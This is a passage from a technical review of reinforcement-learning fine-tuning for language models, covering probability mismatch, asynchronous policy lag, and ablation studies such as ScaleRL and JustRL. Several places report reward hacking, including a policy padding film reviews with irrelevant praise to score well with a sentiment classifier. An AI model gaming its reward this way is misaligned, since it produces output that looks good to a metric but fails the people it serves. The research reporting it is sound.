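Other methods reduce the mismatch at its source. Running everything in FP16, another 16-bit format, makes rounding errors about eight times smaller than in bfloat16, though FP16 covers a narrower range of numbers. For mixtures of experts, the system can record which experts the model used during generation and use the same ones in training.

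Zheng and colleagues had used a similar method, Routing Replay, to handle changes in expert selection between updates. In their 30-billion-parameter model, each update changed about 10% of the experts used for the same answer, and GRPO needed Routing Replay to converge normally. GSPO worked without it, which saves memory and communication. They also expect GSPO to tolerate differences between programs better because it uses only the probability of the whole answer, but they offer this as an intuition, not a test result.

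Tang and colleagues divided the training program's current probability by the generation program's original one and capped the result only from above. The same ratio failed in the second GRPO run with vLLM, so it isn't enough by itself. Ring-Zero's training also started with a KL penalty and used a different form of clipping, but the mismatch still grew as its answers got longer, until restarting from a fine-tuned model reduced it.

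### Policy lag in asynchronous training

Asynchronous systems allow policy lag so that most processors aren't idle while a few very long answers finish. A single answer may contain tokens from several versions of the policy.

In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang and colleagues describe a run that trained on answers ten updates old and collapsed. The effective sample size fell first. Then the KL divergence between the old and current policies rose sharply, and the reward dropped. Capping each answer's weight at 8 delayed the collapse longer than the other masking and clipping methods they tried, but did not prevent it.

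Their method therefore treats a batch with uneven weights as a smaller batch. It multiplies the learning rate by

√( effective share of this batch / effective share with up-to-date data )

If the share drops from 90% to 10%, the learning rate falls to a third. The baseline also changes, to an average of the rewards in which answers with large weights and large gradients count most:

b = Σ w² ‖g‖² R / Σ w² ‖g‖²

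Here g is the gradient of an answer's log-probability. With equal weights and equally large gradients, b is the ordinary group average.

On a task where the model used tools over several turns, synchronous training took 105 hours to reach its best AIME 2025 accuracy. Training with answers up to two updates old matched that accuracy in about 42 hours. Asynchronous training with only a cap on the weights collapsed on the same task.

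### Training without the ratio

The ratio has two roles in PPO and GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues separated by writing one token's gradient as

c × A × ρ × ∇ log π

where A is the advantage, ρ is the ratio, and c is 0 if clipping applies and 1 otherwise. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model on CountDown for 300 steps with two updates per batch. Setting ρ to 1 in this formula, while still using the real ratio to decide when to clip, made almost no difference. Keeping ρ but removing the clipping made GRPO unstable.

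DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GSPO were also stable without the correction. This fits preliminary results in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025), which suggested that GSPO works because it clips whole answers, not because of its importance weights. Dr. GRPO remained stable even without clipping, perhaps because its updates are smaller.

These results come from a small dense model with two updates per batch, where most ratios are close to 1, so there is little to correct. Corrections may still help with older data or mixtures of experts.

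Zhang and colleagues' own method doesn't use old probabilities. It skips very likely answers, those with an average log-probability per token above −0.15, which corresponds to a typical token probability of 0.86. Training took about 18% less time than with GRPO using recomputed probabilities. On the 3-billion-parameter model, average accuracy on four mathematics tests was 26.0%, compared with 25.5% for GRPO. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, it was 34.0%, compared with 33.0%.

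Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse of GRPO with one update per batch to the lack of effective clipping. But the VeXact runs with REINFORCE were stable with one update per batch and no clipping. A lack of clipping is therefore not enough to cause a collapse, and a mismatch between the two programs may have contributed to the one they saw. Repeating their experiment with matching probabilities would test this.

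## Studies that removed the fixes one at a time

Most of the evidence for these fixes comes from separate studies with different models, rewards and code, so it is hard to tell whether, say, a KL penalty matters more than a trained starting model. A few studies changed several of the fixes within a single setup, so their effects can be compared directly.

### Seven tasks with small models

Ramamurthy and colleagues used GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, to continue film reviews. They used T5-base, with 220 million, for six other tasks: writing a sentence from given words (CommonGen), summarizing news, describing a table (ToTTo), translating English into German, answering questions about a story (NarrativeQA), and dialogue. On each task they compared supervised fine-tuning alone, PPO and NLPO alone, and PPO and NLPO after supervised fine-tuning. On five of the seven tasks, three people rated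 each sampled text for quality and fluency.

They tested the most changes on film reviews, using a classifier's score for positive sentiment as the reward and perplexity (lower is better) as the measure of naturalness.

| Setup | Sentiment | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 0.539 | 35.5 |
| PPO | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| PPO with NLPO's mask | 0.611 | 33.8 |
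| PPO after supervised fine-tuning | 0.626 | 35.0 |
| PPO with a discount factor of 1 instead of 0.95 | 0.651 | 41.0 |
| PPO without a KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |

Dropping the KL penalty gave the best sentiment scores. However, the task was to continue the film review naturally as well as positively, and the classifier measures only how positive the text is. A model can score well by adding praise that has nothing to do with the film. Compared with the starting model, perplexity rose by 1.6 with ordinary PPO and by 9.7 without the penalty. A small rise isn't necessarily a bad sign, since supervised fine-tuning also raised perplexity by 3.3, but 9.7 is well beyond that.

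The discount factor had a surprisingly large effect. At 0.95, a token 20 places before the end gets only 36% of the final reward but the full KL penalty, which makes the penalty almost three times as strong relative to the reward. This may be why removing the discount, like weakening the penalty, raised sentiment scores and greatly raised perplexity. Ramamurthy and colleagues concluded that discounting is at least sometimes better for text, though a larger penalty coefficient might have had the same effect.

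### Warm starts, dropout and sampling

Supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning raised the sentiment score on film reviews by only 0.024, but it was necessary on CommonGen, ToTTo and NarrativeQA. These are the three tasks on which Razin and colleagues later found many prompts with almost no variation in reward. On dialogue, reinforcement learning worked better without supervised fine-tuning, probably because the supervised models were poor.

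On CommonGen and ToTTo, the KL penalty did harm when the reference model was the plain pretrained T5. The policy learned to repeat parts of its input. T5 was bad at both tasks, so the penalty held the policy close to a bad model. Copying probably also earned some reward, because the words in the input tend to appear in the reference text too. Using the supervised model as the reference reduced the problem. So on these tasks, removing the supervised start gives the policy a worse starting point and the penalty a worse reference model.

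Ramamurthy and colleagues found two smaller details critical for stability. One was turning off dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training. With dropout on, the training loss often diverged, likely because the same model then gives the same token a different probability on each pass. If one pass gives 0.30 and the next 0.40, PPO's ratio of new to old probability is 1.33 before any update, already past the usual limit of 1.2.

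The other detail was sampling text the same way in training and in use. Otherwise the model could get high rewards in training and still score badly on the test, especially in translation. For example, a model trained on samples from its 50 most likely tokens gets no training in continuing a text that contains a less likely one.

Human ratings mostly agreed with the automatic scores. Adding reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning improved the automatic scores on six of the seven tasks, and the human ratings on three of the five tasks that people judged. On CommonGen the automatic scores improved but the human ratings didn't, which suggests that the policy was exploiting its reward in a way the other automatic measures also failed to detect.

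They also used film reviews to compare spending a data budget on labels for a reward classifier with spending it on examples for supervised fine-tuning. PPO with a classifier trained on a tenth of the labels scored 0.598, almost as high as with all of them, though perplexity rose to 35.9. Training on a learned reward also beat supervised fine-tuning on five times as many examples. This task favors learned rewards because labeling a review as positive is much easier than writing one.

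### PPO without its critic, clipping and token-level credit

Ahmadian and colleagues started with full PPO and removed parts of it. They trained Pythia-6.9B to summarize Reddit posts, and trained both Pythia-6.9B and Llama-7B to answer users helpfully and harmlessly. The reward came from a model trained on human preferences.

"Back to Basics" first tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 for λ in advantage estimation. The reward rose with each increase, so λ = 1, which relies least on the critic, worked best despite its noisier gradient. The paper then turned off clipping and removed the probability ratio, which if anything helped slightly. Finally, it dropped the critic, treated the whole text as one action, and used a running average of past rewards as the baseline.

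The table shows the percentage of the time that GPT-4 preferred each model's text to the dataset's reference text. The last two rows use the leave-one-out baseline.

| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| λ = 1, no clipping or ratio | 70.4 | 36.4 | 52.3 |
| Whole text as one action, no critic | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| Leave-one-out, two samples per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
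| Leave-one-out, four samples per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

The results did not get worse at any step. Removing token-level credit and the critic changed the result by 0.3 to 3 points, so the critic apparently contributed very little. A better baseline improved the result by more than that in all three columns.

Their explanation is that PPO's safeguards came from a field where the policy starts out random, whereas a fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few tokens. After the first token of an answer, their Llama model gave about 60% of the probability to its top choice and over 90% to the top 16, out of a vocabulary of 32,000. They argue that having so few likely tokens makes gradients much less noisy and very large updates rare. Clipping affected less than 5% of the loss on average.

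Ahmadian and colleagues made only two updates per batch, so clipping had little effect. This limits what their experiment can show about it. Yet Zhang and colleagues' GRPO runs, also with two updates per batch, became unstable without clipping. One difference is that Ahmadian and colleagues kept a KL penalty throughout, which they describe as crucial for coherent text. They also kept the supervised start.

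The PPO runs may have been weak, too. On Llama dialogue, PPO's answers averaged 16.5 tokens, compared with 47 for the version without a critic and 61 for leave-one-out with four samples. Answers that short are likely to lose a comparison on helpfulness, whichever algorithm produced them. The learning-rate search covered two values for PPO and three for leave-one-out. On the same summarization data and with a model of the same size, Huang and colleagues got PPO to beat the human summaries nearly 80% of the time. Their judge was GPT-3.5, so the two figures aren't strictly comparable, but a 20-point gap between PPO and a simpler method is probably due in large part to that particular PPO run.

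### ScaleRL: adding fixes and taking them away

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled comparison with a checkable reward, using more than 400,000 GPU-hours. Most runs trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems, after supervised fine-tuning on worked reasoning. Right answers earned 1 and wrong ones −1. The baseline was close to GRPO, with no critic and no KL penalty.

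Because a method that learns quickly at first can level off early, they fitted a curve to each run instead of comparing scores at one moment. With C as the compute used so far and R as the share of held-out problems solved, the curve is

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

R₀ is the starting score, A is the ceiling the run approaches, C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply the score climbs. They estimated their margin of error by repeating one recipe three times. The ceilings differed by at most 0.015 from the typical value, so they treated gaps of less than 0.02 as noise.

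*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* tested each design choice twice. The first test added the choice to a baseline, in runs of about 4,000 GPU-hours. The second started from ScaleRL, a recipe that combined the best choices, and changed one choice back while keeping the others, in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours.

| Choice | Added to the baseline | Removed from ScaleRL |
|---|---|---|
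| 32-bit precision in the last layer | Ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61 | Ceiling about the same |
| CISPO loss instead of DAPO's | Much higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same, slower climb (B = 1.77 instead of 2.01) |
| Leaving out prompts whose answers all score the same | Higher ceiling | Ceiling about the same |
| Dividing advantages by the batch's standard deviation instead of the group's | Little difference | Ceiling about the same |

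Overlap between the fixes could explain the apparent contradiction between the two columns. If either of two changes is enough to prevent the same failure, adding one to a bare baseline produces a large gain, while removing one from a recipe that has both does nothing. The precision fix probably overlaps with CISPO in this way. It reduces the mismatch between the generating and training programs, which does the most damage under losses like GRPO's and DAPO's, and CISPO is less sensitive to that mismatch. When Khatri and colleagues removed the fix from ScaleRL on a large mixture-of-experts model, where mismatches tend to be worse, performance did suffer.

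Each part of a training recipe can look unnecessary in an experiment that only removes parts from the full recipe, but essential in one that only adds parts to a weak baseline.

The length of a run matters as well, because a shorter experiment would have missed the baseline's failure. The baseline became unstable after about 3,500 GPU-hours, once the share of answers cut off at the length limit passed 10%. Runs in which 10% to 15% of answers were cut off usually got worse and didn't recover. ScaleRL kept the share below 5% for more than 90% of training.

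Comparing batch sizes early in training would also be misleading, because it would favor the smaller batch even though the larger one had a higher fitted ceiling. With 768 answers per batch, the ceiling was 0.610, and the curve had made 97% of its total gain by 16,000 GPU-hours. With 2,048, the ceiling was 0.645, but the curve had made only about two thirds of its gain by that point. Entropy fell almost identically in the two runs, so it could not be used to predict the outcome.

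GSPO reached a high ceiling but diverged partway through training several times, although Zheng and colleagues had found it more stable than GRPO. Restarting from a saved checkpoint worked for the 8-billion-parameter runs but not for those with the larger model. Clipping limits about ten times as wide as GSPO's published ones worked better here. Changing DAPO's upper clipping limit changed its ceiling, while CISPO did about equally well with caps of 4, 5 and 8.

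ScaleRL stayed stable for 7,400 steps without a KL penalty, even though the answers it trained on could be up to eight updates old. This adds to the evidence that training can stay stable on old data without the penalty. Every run had a critic-free baseline and a supervised start, so the study doesn't show what would happen without either one.

### Different models, different winners

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Part I*, a study led from Alibaba, tested several common techniques separately on Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters. They used both base models and "aligned" ones that had already had further training, and problem sets of different difficulty. Most of the techniques helped in some of these conditions and not in others:

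- Dividing by the standard deviation destabilized training on easy problems, where the rewards soon became nearly equal. On hard problems it made little difference.
- Raising PPO's upper clipping limit from 1.2 to 1.28 slowed the fall in entropy and improved accuracy on aligned models. On base models it did little for entropy and could reduce accuracy. Clipping affected only about 0.3% of tokens there.
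- Giving every token equal weight in the loss worked better on base models, while giving every answer equal weight usually worked better on aligned ones.
- Ignoring answers that ran past the length limit helped when the limit was 8,000 tokens, but much less at 20,000.

These results could explain some of the contradictory advice in the field, since a paper that tests one model on one dataset covers only one of these cases. Liu and colleagues got higher average accuracy than GRPO or DAPO by adding only two techniques to a PPO loss without a critic: dividing by the batch's standard deviation and weighting tokens equally. However, the bands around their learning curves show how much accuracy fluctuated during training, not how much it would vary between seeds.

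In *JustRL*, He, Qu and colleagues (2025) simplified training further. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model using plain GRPO with a raised upper clipping limit, no KL penalty or entropy bonus, and settings that stayed fixed throughout training. Accuracy rose steadily for more than 4,000 steps, with four updates per batch. The average over nine mathematics tests reached 54.9%, compared with 53.1% for ProRL-V2, which used several training stages, a KL penalty and about twice as many tokens. The same settings worked on a second model. Two popular additions, a penalty on long answers and a more lenient answer checker, seemed to make results worse by reducing exploration.

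The *JustRL* and ProRL-V2 systems differed in many ways at once, so comparing them isn't an ablation. Both *JustRL* starting models had also learned from the reasoning of larger models, so they were about as well prepared for reinforcement learning as a small model can be. The experiment does show that a long run can be stable with very few fixes if the starting model is good and a program checks the answers.

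Results from mathematics may not hold for other tasks, however. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, a 2026 comparison of methods for training a model to search for information, found that GRPO frequently collapsed while PPO and REINFORCE converged. REINFORCE, which had no baseline, was the most accurate of the three. One would expect the opposite from the work on captions and mathematics, where comparing several samples reduced noise reliably and with little computation.

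### How far to trust the ablations

The small size of the models is an obvious weakness of the early evidence. Ramamurthy and colleagues' models had at most 220 million parameters, and something that helps at that size may not help at 7 billion. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared eight training methods on grade-school mathematics at four model sizes. At 1.5 billion parameters, a version of GRPO scored highest, at 58.0%, while SimPO, which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers, scored 38.7%. At 7 billion, SimPO scored highest, at 85.8%.

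This reversal is less dramatic than it looks. The strict scoring penalized answers in the wrong format, and the untrained 3-billion-parameter model scored 10.7% under it but 62.9% when the program accepted other formats. On harder mathematics problems, five methods that had been 19 points apart at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 points of one another. The study also used reinforcement learning only at the two smaller sizes, so it can't show whether the fixes change rank as models grow. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher, Pasumarthi and colleagues, 2025) is a much bigger comparison, with 17 algorithms and 3,500 runs, but it covers only one model size.

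Many of the differences papers report are no larger than the noise. *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model with three seeds per method. Re-evaluating a finished model on another machine, with no random sampling, changed the outcome on 6% to 10% of problems and moved accuracy by up to 2.3 points on the main test and 5.0 on less familiar problems. The 1.8-point lead of *JustRL* over ProRL-V2 is smaller than either of those maximum shifts, although averaging over nine tests and many samples makes it more trustworthy than a single score.

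Repeating training runs with different seeds helps only if the seeds actually affect training. Li discovered that a bug had made some runs identical regardless of seed, so their apparent spread was zero. After fixing the bug, Li found a standard deviation of up to 2 points. A separate test compared 20 variants of one preference-learning method, with five seeds each. The best variant beat the original by 4.1 points, but that lead wasn't statistically significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

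Differences in code can have even larger effects. CISPO was the best loss in ScaleRL, but in Li's experiments it lowered a model's score from 19.6% to 0.15%. The same method was probably not working as intended in both experiments, so reading only one of the papers could leave someone with a mistaken opinion of CISPO.

The kind of reward matters at least as much. ScaleRL and *JustRL* did well without a KL penalty, but their rewards came from programs that check answers. With a learned reward, even a penalty doesn't always prevent reward hacking. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on the scores of a 14-billion-parameter judge, with penalty coefficients from 0 to 0.1. Evaluation with a stronger judge showed similar reward hacking at every setting. In their InstructGPT sweep, Ouyang and colleagues had found a clear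 optimum at 0.01 to 0.02, so a coefficient that works well with one reward model may not help with another.

Even with checkable rewards, the KL penalty and clipping don't always prevent collapse at their usual strengths. In *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025), standard clipping didn't prevent collapse when training reused old answers. Of the KL penalties tested, only a strong one (coefficient 1) prevented catastrophic updates, and it reduced performance.

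No study has yet tested all the main fixes in combination at several model sizes. *Aletheia* (2026) has roughly the right design. It removes one component at a time at 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters, and gives each method the same number of updates. But the components it tests are written reasoning, learning from wrong answers, and sampling new answers during training, so it doesn't cover baselines, masks or KL penalties.

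The gap exists because testing every combination of fixes would take too much compute. Switching six fixes on or off gives 64 combinations, or 576 runs with three model sizes and three seeds. At ScaleRL's 16,000 GPU-hours per run, that would take about 9 million GPU-hours, more than 20 times the compute used in the entire ScaleRL study. A smaller study could test combinations of only the fixes most likely to substitute for one another, such as the KL penalty, clipping, matched probabilities and fresh data. Those four would need 16 combinations, or 144 runs, and most could use small models as long as they ran long enough for a collapse to show up.
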